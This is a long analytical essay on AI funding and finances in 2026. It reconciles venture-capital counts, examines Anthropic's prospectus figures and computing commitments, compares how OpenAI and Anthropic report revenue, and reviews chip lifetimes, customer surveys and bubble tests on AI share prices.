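The data company Crunchbase counted about $300 billion of startup funding worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, of which about 80% went to AI companies. Four companies raised most of the total. KPMG lists $122 billion for OpenAI, $30 billion for Anthropic, $20 billion for xAI, and $16 billion for Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company. OpenAI's round closed at the end of March, was three times the size of its previous largest round, and valued the company at $852 billion.

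Startups raised $205 billion in the second quarter of 2026, which brought the first half to a record $510 billion, according to *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half* (Riley, 2026). They had raised $440 billion in all of 2025 and $375 billion in the previous record half-year, the second half of 2021. Anthropic's $65 billion round in May made up nearly a third of the second quarter's total.

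That round valued Anthropic at $965 billion, or $900 billion before the new cash. Three months earlier it had been valued at $380 billion, including the $30 billion it had just raised, so its existing shares had gained about 137%. PitchBook and NVCA report a rise of 157% because they compare the values before each round, which counts the $30 billion raised in February as part of the gain. They also note that the headline value reflects the highest price paid in a round, and that other investors in the same round may have paid less.

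Worldwide venture funding fell to $159 billion in Crunchbase's third-quarter data, and no company raised more than $10 billion in a single round. But 27 companies closed rounds of at least $1 billion, a record, compared with 14 companies in the first quarter and 16 in the second, according to International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026). Databricks, a data company, and Safe Superintelligence, an AI laboratory founded in 2024, raised the most, at $5 billion each. AI's share of funding fell slightly to 64%, still 14 percentage points higher than a year earlier. Half of the quarter's money went to companies founded since 2022.

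OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Waymo raised $253 billion of the $412.7 billion in US venture funding in the first half of 2026. Other megadeals, rounds of $100 million or more, came to about $108 billion, and smaller rounds to $51 billion. The smaller rounds' share of the money fell from 44% in 2024 to 12.5% because the total grew. Their dollar amount changed little, from about $94 billion in 2024 to $106 billion in 2025 and an annual rate of $103 billion in 2026.

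Silverio argues that the concentration of funding leaves good ideas outside AI without money, and notes that biotech, health and financial technology companies in North America received about half as much funding in 2025 as in 2021. But 2021 was the peak of a boom. In early 2026, American startups outside AI were raising about $114 billion a year, close to the $118 billion they raised in 2019, although a dollar now buys less. NVCA's 2026 Yearbook gives a better description of the 2025 market, calling it "two markets stacked on top of each other".

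### Reconciling the counts

Four organizations publish widely quoted totals, and they do not agree.

| Count | Area | First quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crunchbase | World | $305 billion | $159 billion | –48% |
| KPMG, with PitchBook's data | World | $331 billion | $171 billion | –48% |
| CB Insights | World | $291 billion | $187 billion | –36% |
| PitchBook and NVCA | United States | $267 billion | $98 billion | –63% |

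KPMG's third-quarter figure comes from Financial News' *AI megadeals drive venture capital to $170.9bn in third quarter* (2026), and the American figure comes from NVCA (2026). The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported CB Insights' numbers in *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026). The CB Insights first-quarter total is calculated here from the nine-month total of $698.3 billion and the changes between quarters.

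Much of the disagreement is about what counts as venture capital. PitchBook counts any round in which a startup sells shares to outside individuals, funds or corporations, but excludes rounds that consist only of debt. CB Insights uses a broader definition, and its list of large European deals for the third quarter includes $2.2 billion for Liverpool Football Club. It also lists another $10 billion for OpenAI in that quarter, which is not among Crunchbase's largest rounds. SoftBank was then paying its share of OpenAI's March round in instalments, so CB Insights may have counted the same money twice. These two items account for $12 billion of the $28 billion gap between CB Insights and Crunchbase.

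Instalments complicate every count of venture funding. PitchBook and NVCA note that investors had already committed $15 billion of Anthropic's $65 billion, which matches the $5 billion from Amazon and $10 billion from Google announced in April. The new money was therefore $50 billion. SoftBank made its last payment for OpenAI's round in October, six months after the data firms had recorded the full $122 billion. Quarterly totals therefore show when companies announced or closed their rounds, and the cash arrives more evenly than they suggest. The data firms also add deals they learn about late. Crunchbase's nine-month total of $679 billion is about $15 billion more than the sum of the quarterly figures it first published.

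The share of venture funding that went to the largest rounds depends on which total is used. The four largest rounds of the first quarter, $188 billion together, were 57% of KPMG's world total, 62% of Crunchbase's revised world total and 70% of PitchBook's American total. Crunchbase had first put the share at about 65%. OpenAI and Anthropic raised $217 billion in the first half of 2026, which Riley reports as 43% of the world's startup funding and Silverio as 53% of America's. Both are right because they use different totals. On PitchBook's data, the American share of the world total fell from about 81% in the first quarter to 58% in the third, because American companies had raised the giant rounds and those rounds had stopped.

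The AI share is the least reliable of these numbers. PitchBook lets a company belong to several categories, and its AI category includes Stripe, which processes payments, and Polymarket, which runs a betting market. When AI is fashionable, almost any software company has reason to describe itself as an AI company. The 86% share therefore does not measure how much of the money went into building AI, although OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI alone raised $237 billion, or 57% of the American total.

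### Who supplies the money

American startups raised $515.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, 44% more than in the whole of 2021, according to NVCA. US venture funds raised only $108.5 billion in the same period. They can also spend money raised in earlier years, but even in their best year, 2022, they raised $222 billion. Most of the money for the largest rounds has to come from sources other than US venture funds.

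Rounds with at least one corporate investor made up 82.6% of US venture deal value in the first half of 2026, but only 21.1% of deals, the lowest share in a decade. Their share of deal value was nearly half from 2014 to 2024, according to Axios (2025). Among American AI companies, such rounds account for 87.9% of deal value, according to *资本即产能* (Huxiu, 2026), a Chinese review of US venture investors that draws on a July PitchBook note.

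These percentages count the whole value of every round that a corporate investor joined, as KPMG explains about its own series, so they do not mean that corporations supplied 80% to 90% of the money. Google and Amazon supplied about 23% of Anthropic's $65 billion round, but all $65 billion counts. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank promised $110 billion of OpenAI's $122 billion, or 90%. Together the two rounds included $125 billion from corporations, 30% of all US venture money in the first half of 2026. The full corporate share is higher, because corporations also put money into other rounds, including Anthropic's in February. If they had supplied 90% of every round they joined, their share would be about 74%. Even 30% is a very large share for investors who are mostly also suppliers.

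The other big source is crossover investors, the mutual funds, hedge funds and sovereign wealth funds that mostly buy listed shares. They took part in rounds worth $325 billion in the first half of 2026, more than double their total for all of 2025, while the number of deals they joined fell to its lowest since 2019. They spread their money more widely in the last boom. The *Q3 2025 PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2025) reports that they joined 60% of megadeals in 2021 and 37% in 2025.

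The money flowing into American venture funds fell by two-thirds between 2022 and 2025. On Gompers and Lerner's estimates, that should have lowered the prices funds pay by roughly 10% to 26%. Instead, the median value of companies at the latest funding stages more than doubled between 2025 and the first half of 2026, to about $2 billion. The comparison is loose because their estimates come from a much smaller market three decades ago, but if venture funds were driving the boom, as in a classic venture cycle, prices should have fallen when the funds raised less money.

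A classic venture cycle turns down when exits stop and limited partners run short of cash. Nvidia, Amazon and Google don't depend on exits, so they could keep funding developers through a bad year for listings, or stop during a good one if, for instance, their own shareholders objected to the spending. As suppliers, they earn revenue from developers as well as a return on the shares, so they may accept a price that a pension fund would refuse. The valuation of a round they lead is therefore weaker evidence of what the company is worth.

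The older cycle may be starting again alongside the new one. SpaceX listed in June at $1.7 trillion, more than all US venture-backed exits of the previous five years combined, and Anthropic followed in November. Once the lock-ups end, early investors can sell their shares, and limited partners will then have cash for new funds. After the last peak in exits, fundraising kept rising for a year. This time the proceeds will go to fewer investors, because most venture funds own no SpaceX or Anthropic shares.

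### Herding or a bet on a few winners

Careful investors might also concentrate their money in a few developers. Suppose $100 billion is available and a competitive model needs $30 billion of computing and research. Three developers could each get enough, but if investors split the money evenly among ten, each would get $10 billion and none could compete. If the industry has room for only a few firms, backing the leaders heavily makes more sense than spreading money across laboratories too underfunded to compete. Investors also responded to results to some extent, since Anthropic's revenue was growing extremely fast when its valuation more than doubled.

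This defence also has to justify the prices investors paid. Those who bought at the March and May valuations valued OpenAI and Anthropic at about $1.8 trillion together. For investors to earn a required return of 12% a year, the companies' existing shares would have to be worth about $5.6 trillion on average in ten years, not counting any new shares the companies sell. That is possible for two dominant firms in a very large industry, but harder if competition holds their profits down.

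Some buyers were clearly copying others. Zheng and Wilkins found that buyers of second-hand private shares often have no right to see the company's accounts. Even so, 62% of the AI trades on the resale platform EquityZen in the second quarter were above the price of the company's last round. Many buyers did not own shares directly but bought into vehicles that held them, sometimes through several layers. In May Anthropic named eight firms that it had not authorized to trade its stock, and for a few days investors feared their holdings were void. Someone who pays a premium without seeing the accounts must be relying largely on the judgement of earlier investors. But the resale market is small next to the main rounds, and the investors who led those rounds had far more information.

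The later quarters are harder to explain as a bet on a few winners. Seven of the sixteen companies that raised $1 billion or more in the second quarter were frontier laboratories, by Crunchbase's classification, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and StepFun in China. In the third quarter, Safe Superintelligence and Mistral raised $8.5 billion between them. If investors believed that only two or three developers could survive, they would have little reason to fund so many others, unless they saw each as a long shot with a large payoff. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's findings fit the long-shot explanation, and so does the small size of these rounds compared with OpenAI's. But fear of missing the next Anthropic would lead to the same deals, and funding records don't show which motive investors had. PitchBook and NVCA warn that even if AI delivers what investors hope, many of those who bought into a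 wide field of companies at high prices will lose money.

Anthropic's listing let a larger group of investors, with access to audited accounts, price the company. Its first-day value of roughly $1.75 trillion was about 80% above the May round, so the private buyers had paid less than public investors were willing to pay. However, first-day prices have been a poor guide to later value, as only three of the ten largest US technology listings before 2026 had gained value a year later.

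## Company accounts and customer surveys: revenue, losses and commitments

Private developers such as OpenAI do not have to publish their accounts, but Anthropic had to in order to list its shares. On 26 October 2026 it filed a prospectus, which describes a company to buyers of its shares, and by 17 November it had filed its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). An earlier amendment added results for the quarter to 30 September. Those results are unaudited, but a company is legally liable for false statements in a prospectus, so the prospectus figures are more reliable than those developers give to reporters and private investors.

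### Anthropic's third quarter

Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. The table combines figures from Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, and *Anthropic*, a profile by the private research firm Sacra. The first-quarter costs and result come from subtracting the later quarters.

| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
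|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | 132% | 144% | 47% |
| Computing and infrastructure costs | $3.4 billion | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Revenue per dollar of computing | $1.40 | $2.08 | $1.72 |
| Operating result | –$1.7 billion | +$1.0 billion | –$0.6 billion |

Anthropic's growth slowed in dollars as well as in percentage terms. It added $6.8 billion of quarterly revenue in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third. Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts explain little of the slowdown. They cost about $600 million, and without them growth would have been about 52%, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

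Costs rose faster than sales. Anthropic spent more on computing in the third quarter than in the whole first half of the year. It attributes the operating loss of $567 million mainly to $5.0 billion of computing that it rented at short notice, and to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching its employees' charitable donations. The short-term computing made up about half of its computing costs and was much more expensive than capacity under multi-year contracts, though Anthropic does not say by how much. If long-term capacity cost half as much and Anthropic had used it instead, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.9 billion.

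Anthropic also reports an adjusted operating profit of $2.5 billion, or 15% of revenue, before deducting the donations and about $1 billion of share-based pay. Excluding the donations is reasonable if they do not recur. Share-based pay does recur, and the other shareholders bear its cost by owning less of the company.

The net loss was far larger, at $23.3 billion, because $21.9 billion of it came from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments. For example, an investor might lend $1 billion through a note that converts into shares at a company value of $100 billion. If the company's value rises to $300 billion, those shares are worth about $3 billion. The company must then record an extra $2 billion in liabilities and a $2 billion loss, although it has paid out no money. Anthropic's net loss was so large because its value had risen so fast. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue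 but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that the same charge accounts for $94 billion of the company's $104 billion net loss over nine months. Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash over that period.

### OpenAI's loss and its two revenue figures

OpenAI had about $10 billion of revenue in the third quarter, nearly 50% more than in the second and almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Its adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. These figures come from investor documents that reporters saw, so outsiders can't check what the adjustments leave out. They are known to leave out pay in shares, which came to $2.6 billion, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), which cites *The Wall Street Journal*.

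| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | About $10 billion |
| Adjusted operating result | +$2.5 billion | –$10.9 billion |
| Result including pay in shares | –$0.6 billion, also including donations | About –$13.5 billion |
| Loss per dollar of revenue, adjusted | None | $1.09, down from $1.50 |

OpenAI's loss is growing more slowly than its sales, as it would at a company on the way to profit, but this would need to continue for several years for OpenAI to get there. More than a billion people use ChatGPT each week, and most of them pay nothing. OpenAI began showing them advertisements in February, and by August these were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026). That is about 2% of OpenAI's total revenue.

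The revenue row is not a fair comparison because the two companies count sales through partners differently. Businesses often buy access to a model from a cloud provider, which keeps part of the price. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) explains that if a customer pays $100 through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full $100 as gross revenue and lists the provider's cut as an expense. On certain partner sales, OpenAI records only its own share, or net revenue. Accounting rules allow either method, depending on who controls the relationship with the customer and who is responsible for delivering the service.

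Suppose the cloud provider keeps $30 of the $100, and computing costs the developer $40. The developer makes $30 under both methods, which is a 30% margin on $100 of revenue under gross accounting and a 43% margin on $70 under net accounting. A developer that reports gross revenue looks larger and less profitable than an identical one that reports net.

This difference caused the confusion over OpenAI's annualized revenue, which is the latest period's revenue scaled up to a full year. News outlets widely reported $70 billion in September 2026, and the figure became $50 billion in October. The $20 billion gap is money that partners keep, not lost sales. OpenAI had calculated the higher figure because investors wanted one that matched Anthropic's method. Landymore describes the lower figure as falling short of what OpenAI had told investors, which is true, but the $70 billion was the correct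 figure to compare with Anthropic's revenue.

If the same proportion held throughout the third quarter, OpenAI's gross revenue was about $14 billion, fairly close to Anthropic's $17 billion. The loss would still be $10.9 billion, or about 78 cents per dollar of gross revenue. The choice between gross and net revenue matters more to people who value companies as a multiple of sales. At the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI was seeking in November, investors would pay 25 times its annualized net revenue but 18 times the gross figure.

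Gross figures also inflate industry totals by counting some money twice. If a customer spends $100, and Anthropic records all of it while a cloud provider records its $30 fee, the two companies together report $130 of AI revenue.

Annualized revenue is also limited because it depends on the latest month. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $40 billion a year, but its September revenue was already equivalent to $50 billion a year and stayed near that level for the next two months. If it remains there through December, fourth-quarter revenue will be about $12.5 billion, and OpenAI could truthfully report 25% quarterly growth even though monthly revenue had been roughly flat since September.

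### Why profitable models can leave a developer with a loss

A developer can lose money every year even if every model it trains is a good investment. Suppose each model earns twice its training cost in the year after its release, after paying for the computing used to answer customers' requests. Suppose each new model also costs four times as much to train as the last, until the fourth year.

| Year | Earned by last year's model | Spent training the next one | Company's result |
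|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | $1 billion | –$1 billion |
| 2 | $2 billion | $4 billion | –$2 billion |
| 3 | $8 billion | $16 billion | –$8 billion |
| 4 | $32 billion | $16 billion | +$16 billion |

If a model that cost T earns m times its cost, and the next one costs g times as much, the company's result for the year is

$$mT-gT=(m-g)T$$

The company loses money whenever training costs grow faster than the return on each model, and the loss grows as the models get bigger. Accounting makes the losses more visible, because developers generally record research as a cost immediately, while a factory owner spreads the cost of a building over decades.

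Anthropic's accounts fit the first half of this argument. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, on revenue of $16.3 billion, which leaves $13.9 billion for research and other expenses. Its figure of $9.7 billion for research computing is doubtful, because *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (EconoTimes, 2026) puts the company's spending on all computing and infrastructure in the period at $8.9 billion. The higher figure probably includes other research costs, such as staff. The filing does not report profit by model, so outsiders cannot work out what any one model has earned.

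The second half of the argument, that profit appears once training costs level off, assumes that customers stay. The research on AI depreciation found that a frontier model loses most of its market share within a year, largely to rivals' newer models. If a developer stopped increasing its training budget while its competitors kept increasing theirs, the $32 billion in the table would probably shrink. Training the next model is therefore partly a cost of keeping existing customers. The companies can all stop raising their budgets together only if they all run out of money or better models stop attracting business.

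### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic's future commitments are much larger than its losses. They were $895.4 billion in the first November amendment and $900.9 billion in a version filed eight days later, almost all for computing and infrastructure. *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026) reports that a draft prospectus Reuters saw about a month earlier had given a figure of at least $518 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives the schedule, which can be used to calculate yearly averages.

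| Period | Total due | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion | $30 billion |

About half of Anthropic's contract commitments fall due by the end of 2030, an average of $106 billion a year. Annual payments under existing contracts then drop sharply, although Anthropic will certainly sign more contracts before 2031.

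Anthropic may never have to pay some of this money. About $213.8 billion of the earlier total belongs to contracts that it can end, or that start only if certain conditions are met, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). One example is a contract described in SpaceX's prospectus. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing until May 2029, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Payments from October 2026 add up to $40 billion, but either side can cancel on ninety days' notice, so Anthropic could leave after paying $3.75 billion. SpaceX might also cancel one day to use the computing itself, since it owns the rival developer xAI.

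Some of Anthropic's long-term contracts are "take-or-pay", so it owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity. The total leaves out computing agreements without fixed prices, which Anthropic expects to cost another $150 billion to $175 billion.

Anthropic's customers have committed to very little spending. Most can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, and usage fees made up 79% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. At the end of September, customers had contracted for $13.8 billion of services that Anthropic had not yet delivered, enough to pay for about ten weeks of Anthropic's own commitments for the coming year. The contracted amount grew by 28% in a quarter, as Anthropic offered large customers lower prices for multi-year contracts with minimum payments. These discounts account for part of the $600 million it lost to lower prices.

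Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company plans its commitments around a growth scenario it expects to beat about nine times out of ten. This is cautious if the company has estimated the range of possible growth correctly. But Anthropic's revenue had grown more than tenfold in a year, which is a poor basis for estimating how weak a bad year could be.

### How fast revenue has to grow

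At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue is about $68 billion a year, so its commitments equal about 13 years of revenue. Sacra estimates that annualized revenue reached $80 billion by the end of October, which would lower the ratio to 11 years. The broadcaster DW quotes an estimate of close to $1 trillion for OpenAI's commitments, equal to about 20 years of net annualized revenue or 14 years of gross. OpenAI's ratio is much less certain because the company has not published a schedule or its cancellation terms.

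These ratios compare payments spread over as much as 19 years with a single year's sales. It is more useful to ask what revenue would cover each year's bill. If a developer can spend a share s of its revenue on computing, and the year's bill is C, it needs revenue of

$$R=\frac{C}{s}$$

Anthropic spent 58% of its revenue on computing in the third quarter and roughly broke even. In the second quarter it spent 48% and made a profit. The table applies these shares to the average computing bill of $117 billion a year from late 2027 to 2030. The growth rates run from the middle of the third quarter of 2026 to May 2029, the midpoint of that period.

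| Share of revenue spent on computing | Revenue needed | Growth needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $117 billion | 22% |
| 58%, as in the third quarter | $202 billion | 49% |
| 48%, as in the second quarter | $244 billion | 59% |
| 40% | $293 billion | 70% |

Anthropic needs to grow by about half each year to keep breaking even, and it grew by 47% in the last quarter alone. Sacra estimates that annualized revenue rose from $65 billion in July to $80 billion in October, a pace that would more than double it in a year. Growth could therefore slow a good deal and Anthropic would still break even. However, few companies have ever tripled sales from $68 billion in under three years, and the table leaves out contracts without fixed prices and any new ones.

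In a harsher test, growth stops now and revenue stays at $80 billion a year, with 58% of it going to computing. Anthropic could then pay $197 billion from sales by the end of 2030. It also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit at the end of September, which brings the total to $344 billion against a computing bill of $452 billion. The Associated Press reported that the final base offering in its November listing was 980 million shares at $83, or about $81 billion. That money would close most of the gap, and cancelling some contracts could close the rest. If revenue instead fell to $40 billion a year, perhaps because of a price war, sales would pay for only about $99 billion of computing, and the gap after the listing would be about $125 billion. Anthropic could cover that only by cancelling more than half of the $213.8 billion in commitments it might be able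 to avoid, or by finding investors during a slump.

By this test Anthropic is not financially fragile in the near term, since it could survive several years without growth. In that case its shareholders would do much worse than its creditors, because the company would have spent all its cash on computing by 2030 and would be worth far less than its price at listing.

### How long the chips last

These sums treat computing as an annual expense. For the companies that own the data centres, the yearly cost depends on how long the chips last. UBS's figures for a one-gigawatt site imply a total cost of about $55 billion, including $35 billion of Nvidia equipment. Assuming the other $20 billion lasts 20 years and investors require 10% a year, the site must earn enough in its first year to cover, before power and staff, $12.3 billion if the chips last six years and $18.2 billion if they last three.

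A chip's useful life usually ends before it breaks. An owner will keep running an old chip as long as customers pay more than the cost of its power and space. If an hour of its work costs 50 cents to produce, the chip is worth running when that hour sells for $2, but not when newer chips push the price down to 40 cents. Chip lifetimes therefore depend on how scarce computing is. The high price that Anthropic paid for short-term capacity in 2026 suggests that owners were still earning well from older chips, which favours the longer estimates of chip life. But that price came from a shortage, and the same chips could lose most of their value quickly if supply caught up with demand.

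Renting does not protect developers from this. Suppose a developer agrees to pay $10 billion a year for six years, and after three years new chips can do the same work for a third of the cost. The developer still owes $30 billion for computing that a rival can rent for $10 billion. Under a short contract, the data centre's owner would have borne that loss. Short-term capacity therefore costs more partly because the developer can leave.

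Some of Anthropic's longest contracts will outlast several generations of chips. Cape Fear Advisors found a 20-year lease of about 401 megawatts at a Kentucky campus owned by the data-centre company TeraWulf. Such a lease normally covers the buildings and power but not the chips. At Nvidia's price of $35 billion per gigawatt, filling the site once would cost $14 billion. Keeping it filled for 20 years, at constant prices, would cost about $47 billion if chips last six years and $94 billion if they last three. Anthropic has not yet ordered most of those chips, so using everything it has leased would cost more than its published commitments.

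### Bain's $6 trillion

The consulting firm Bain estimated in 2026 that AI would have to bring in $6 trillion a year by 2031 to sustain the build-out, and that today's uses could reach $1.2–1.8 trillion (quoted in Francis, *Is there an AI bubble?*). At least $4.2 trillion would therefore have to come from uses that barely exist yet. The $6 trillion is about 5% of the world's current economic output, while the combined annualized revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI is about $118 billion.

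The result depends heavily on the assumed ratio of capital spending to revenue. In the Goldman Sachs model that Wang and Chen cite, AI-related capital spending reaches about $1.6 trillion a year by 2031, which is a little over a quarter of $6 trillion in revenue. If AI companies could sustain capital spending at 40% of revenue, they would need $4 trillion in revenue, and at 50% they would need $3.2 trillion.

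The revenue needed can be estimated separately from the cost of the equipment. Suppose spending rises steadily from Goldman's $765 billion in 2026 to $1.6 trillion in 2031 and everything bought lasts six years. In 2031, owners would have to recover about $1.1 trillion of past spending. A 10% return on the capital still in use would add about $450 billion, and power, staff and upkeep might add $300 billion, though that last figure is a guess. Data centres would then need about $1.9 trillion from the companies that use them. If those companies spend 58% of their own revenue on computing, as Anthropic did, they need about $3.3 trillion from final customers. That is a little over half of Bain's figure, but roughly twice what Bain expects from today's uses.

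Bain's other assumption, that today's uses can be separated from future ones, is also weak. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, reached $1 billion of annualized revenue within six months of its launch and $2.5 billion by February 2026, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. A 2024 estimate would probably have attributed most of that revenue to uses that did not yet exist. But programming may be an unusually easy market, because software can be tested automatically and programmers are expensive.

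The industry needs the $6 trillion only if spending is to continue on its present path. If revenue falls short, companies can build less, since most of the spending forecast for 2029 to 2031 is not under contract. They would still lose money on what they have already built or signed for, so how much they lose depends on how early they notice the shortfall.

### Who pays in the end

Developers' revenue is better evidence of lasting demand when it comes from customers spending their own earnings than when it comes from start-ups spending investors' money, because those start-ups would spend less if venture funding fell.

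A start-up might sell a programming tool for $20 a month and pay a model developer $25 a month for each user. Customers then supply $20 of the developer's revenue and venture investors supply the other $5. If funding stops, the start-up has to raise its price, limit use or close. The developer loses at least the $5, and perhaps the whole $25 if users refuse to pay more. A start-up that charges $40 for the same tool can pay the developer entirely from customers' money, even if a venture fund owns it.

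In 2025, two customers each provided 12% of Anthropic's revenue of $4.6 billion. Anthropic's prospectus does not name them. Some investors guessed that they were Cursor, a programming tool that depended partly on venture money, and GitHub Copilot, which belongs to Microsoft, a company that has since become an Anthropic investor and supplier. Both sell access to several developers' models, and Cursor has since built its own model on one from the Chinese developer Moonshot.

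Anthropic's customer base has since broadened. In the first nine months of 2026, no customer provided more than 10% of revenue, and the five largest provided about 25%, a share that fell to 21% in the third quarter. The more than 11,900 customers that had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous year supplied 74% of revenue. The remaining $9 billion came from about 40 million smaller customers, or roughly $230 each, close to the price of a $20 monthly subscription for a year. These customers are mostly individuals and small businesses, and a fall in venture funding would hardly affect the revenue they provide.

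No developer publishes the share of its revenue that comes from start-ups, but funding records allow a rough estimate. American AI start-ups, excluding OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Waymo, raised about $100 billion in the first half of 2026. If they spend a tenth of what they raise on access to models, that is about $20 billion a year, or a sixth of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined annualized revenue. If they spend a fifth, it is about a third of that revenue. Both spending rates are assumptions, but even at the lower one, a funding slump that ended this spending would cost the two companies about $5 billion a quarter, more than half of their combined revenue growth in the third quarter.

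Anthropic would also lose revenue if it enforced its own rules more strictly. It estimates that customers who break its usage policy or commercial terms provided 5–7% of revenue over nine months, or about $2 billion. Those sales are already counted in its growth.

### What customers report

Surveys of business customers are less encouraging than the sales figures. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports that Bain surveyed nearly 1,000 companies and concluded that after they invested in AI "the value didn't arrive", with many reporting disappointing cost savings. On the day Anthropic first filed to go public, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called corporate concern over costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far". The survey measures savings, so it would miss the benefit to a company that uses AI to write more valuable software with the same staff. Bain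 also has a commercial interest in the finding, because it sells advice to companies that are unhappy with their results.

The best-known negative finding is older and rests on much less evidence. In July 2025 *The GenAI Divide*, a report from the NANDA project at MIT, stated that 95% of organizations were getting no return from generative AI. It was based on interviews with people at 52 organizations, 153 survey responses from managers at conferences, and a review of about 300 publicly announced projects. Critics objected that the sample was small and not random, and that the researchers counted a project as a success only if it had a measurable effect on profit or productivity within about six months. The 95% figure is also too high as a failure rate for pilots. For specialized AI tools, 20% of organizations had reached a pilot and 5% had put a tool into full use, so about a quarter of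 those that ran a pilot went on to full use. For general chatbots such as ChatGPT, 40% of all organizations had reached full use. NANDA also develops technology for connecting AI agents, the kind of product that the report recommended.

In McKinsey's 2025 survey, *The State of AI*, 88% of nearly 2,000 respondents said their organizations regularly used AI in at least one part of the business, but only 39% reported any effect on operating profit. The respondents were managers describing their own companies, and those interested in AI were probably more likely to answer. The US Census Bureau, which surveys a representative sample of firms, found that only about 9% were using AI to produce goods or services in mid-2025. The two results are compatible because the Census Bureau counts every firm equally, and most firms are small. Large firms account for most spending on AI, so McKinsey's sample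 is closer to the developers' market.

All three of these 2025 surveys came before most of the growth in developers' revenue. Anthropic's later accounts put its net revenue retention at about 900%, meaning that existing customers were spending, on average, nine times as much as a year earlier. Companies rarely increase their spending that much on a product they consider useless, although they might if they feared falling behind their competitors.

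A company can report retention of 900% even after losing half its customers. Suppose ten customers each paid $1 million last year. Five have left, four still pay $1 million, and one now pays $86 million. Their total spending rose from $10 million to $90 million, so retention is 900%. Anthropic does not report how many customers leave, which would be the best single measure of renewal.

Business seems to move easily between developers. Sacra notes that many companies use both OpenAI and Anthropic and shift work between them as new models come out. Spellbook, which makes software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. Such switching keeps prices down and makes each developer's long-term commitments riskier than the industry's as a whole, though it does not reduce total demand for AI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman,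 says the company's business sales doubled in the third quarter and now make up more than half of its revenue. Companies that signed yearly contracts during the 2026 surge will reach their first renewals in 2027, when Anthropic's computing bill is due to rise from about $71 billion to $117 billion a year.

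## Market prices: bubble tests, share values and borrowing costs

Economists have looked for signs of a bubble in share prices because share prices depend on the profits investors expect over the coming decades, while company accounts cover past quarters. Peter Phillips, Shuping Shi and Jun Yu published the standard test in 2015.

### How the test works

The test looks for explosive growth, in which a price rises faster the higher it gets. The regression behind it, which Wang and Chen describe, is

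$$y_t-y_{t-1}=\alpha+\beta\,y_{t-1}+\gamma_1(y_{t-1}-y_{t-2})+\dots+\gamma_k(y_{t-k}-y_{t-k-1})+\varepsilon_t$$

Here y is usually the logarithm of a share price, or of its ratio to dividends, and the left side is its change over one period. The constant α is a steady drift, the γ terms allow for short-lived momentum, and ε is random variation. The coefficient β links the next change to the current level. If β is zero, the price follows a random walk, and its level doesn't help predict its next move. If β is above zero, the expected growth rate rises with the price. For example, if β is 0.05 a week, drift is zero, and y is the logarithm of the share price divided by $100, the expected rise over the next week is about 0.5% at a price of $110 and 3.5% at $200.

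A researcher runs this regression on one stretch of the data and divides the estimate of β by its standard error. Because a short bubble can be hidden in a long average, the researcher repeats the calculation for every possible start and end date and keeps the largest result. The largest of thousands of results is often high by luck, so the researcher also runs the same search on simulated random walks. If fewer than 5% of them produce a value as large, the test is positive. A positive result means that the price accelerated in a way that random walks rarely do, but the test does not compare the price with anything the company earns.

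### Results for AI shares

*Is There an AI Bubble? Robust Date-Stamping for Periods of Exuberance* (Sarkar and Wells, 2026) tests the daily share prices of twelve companies for explosive growth: Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Tesla, Nvidia, TSMC, Broadcom, ASML, Micron and Palantir. An earlier version of the test, from 2011, assumes that a share's volatility stays constant. AI shares are much more volatile in some months than in others, and that version can mistake a volatile period for explosive growth. Sarkar and Wells's version allows volatility to change.

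| Period | Companies tested | Positive on the 2011 test | Positive on the new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2020 | 11 | 10 | 1 (Tesla) |
| 2022–2026 | 12 | 11 | 6 (Alphabet, Broadcom, Micron, Nvidia, Palantir, TSMC) |

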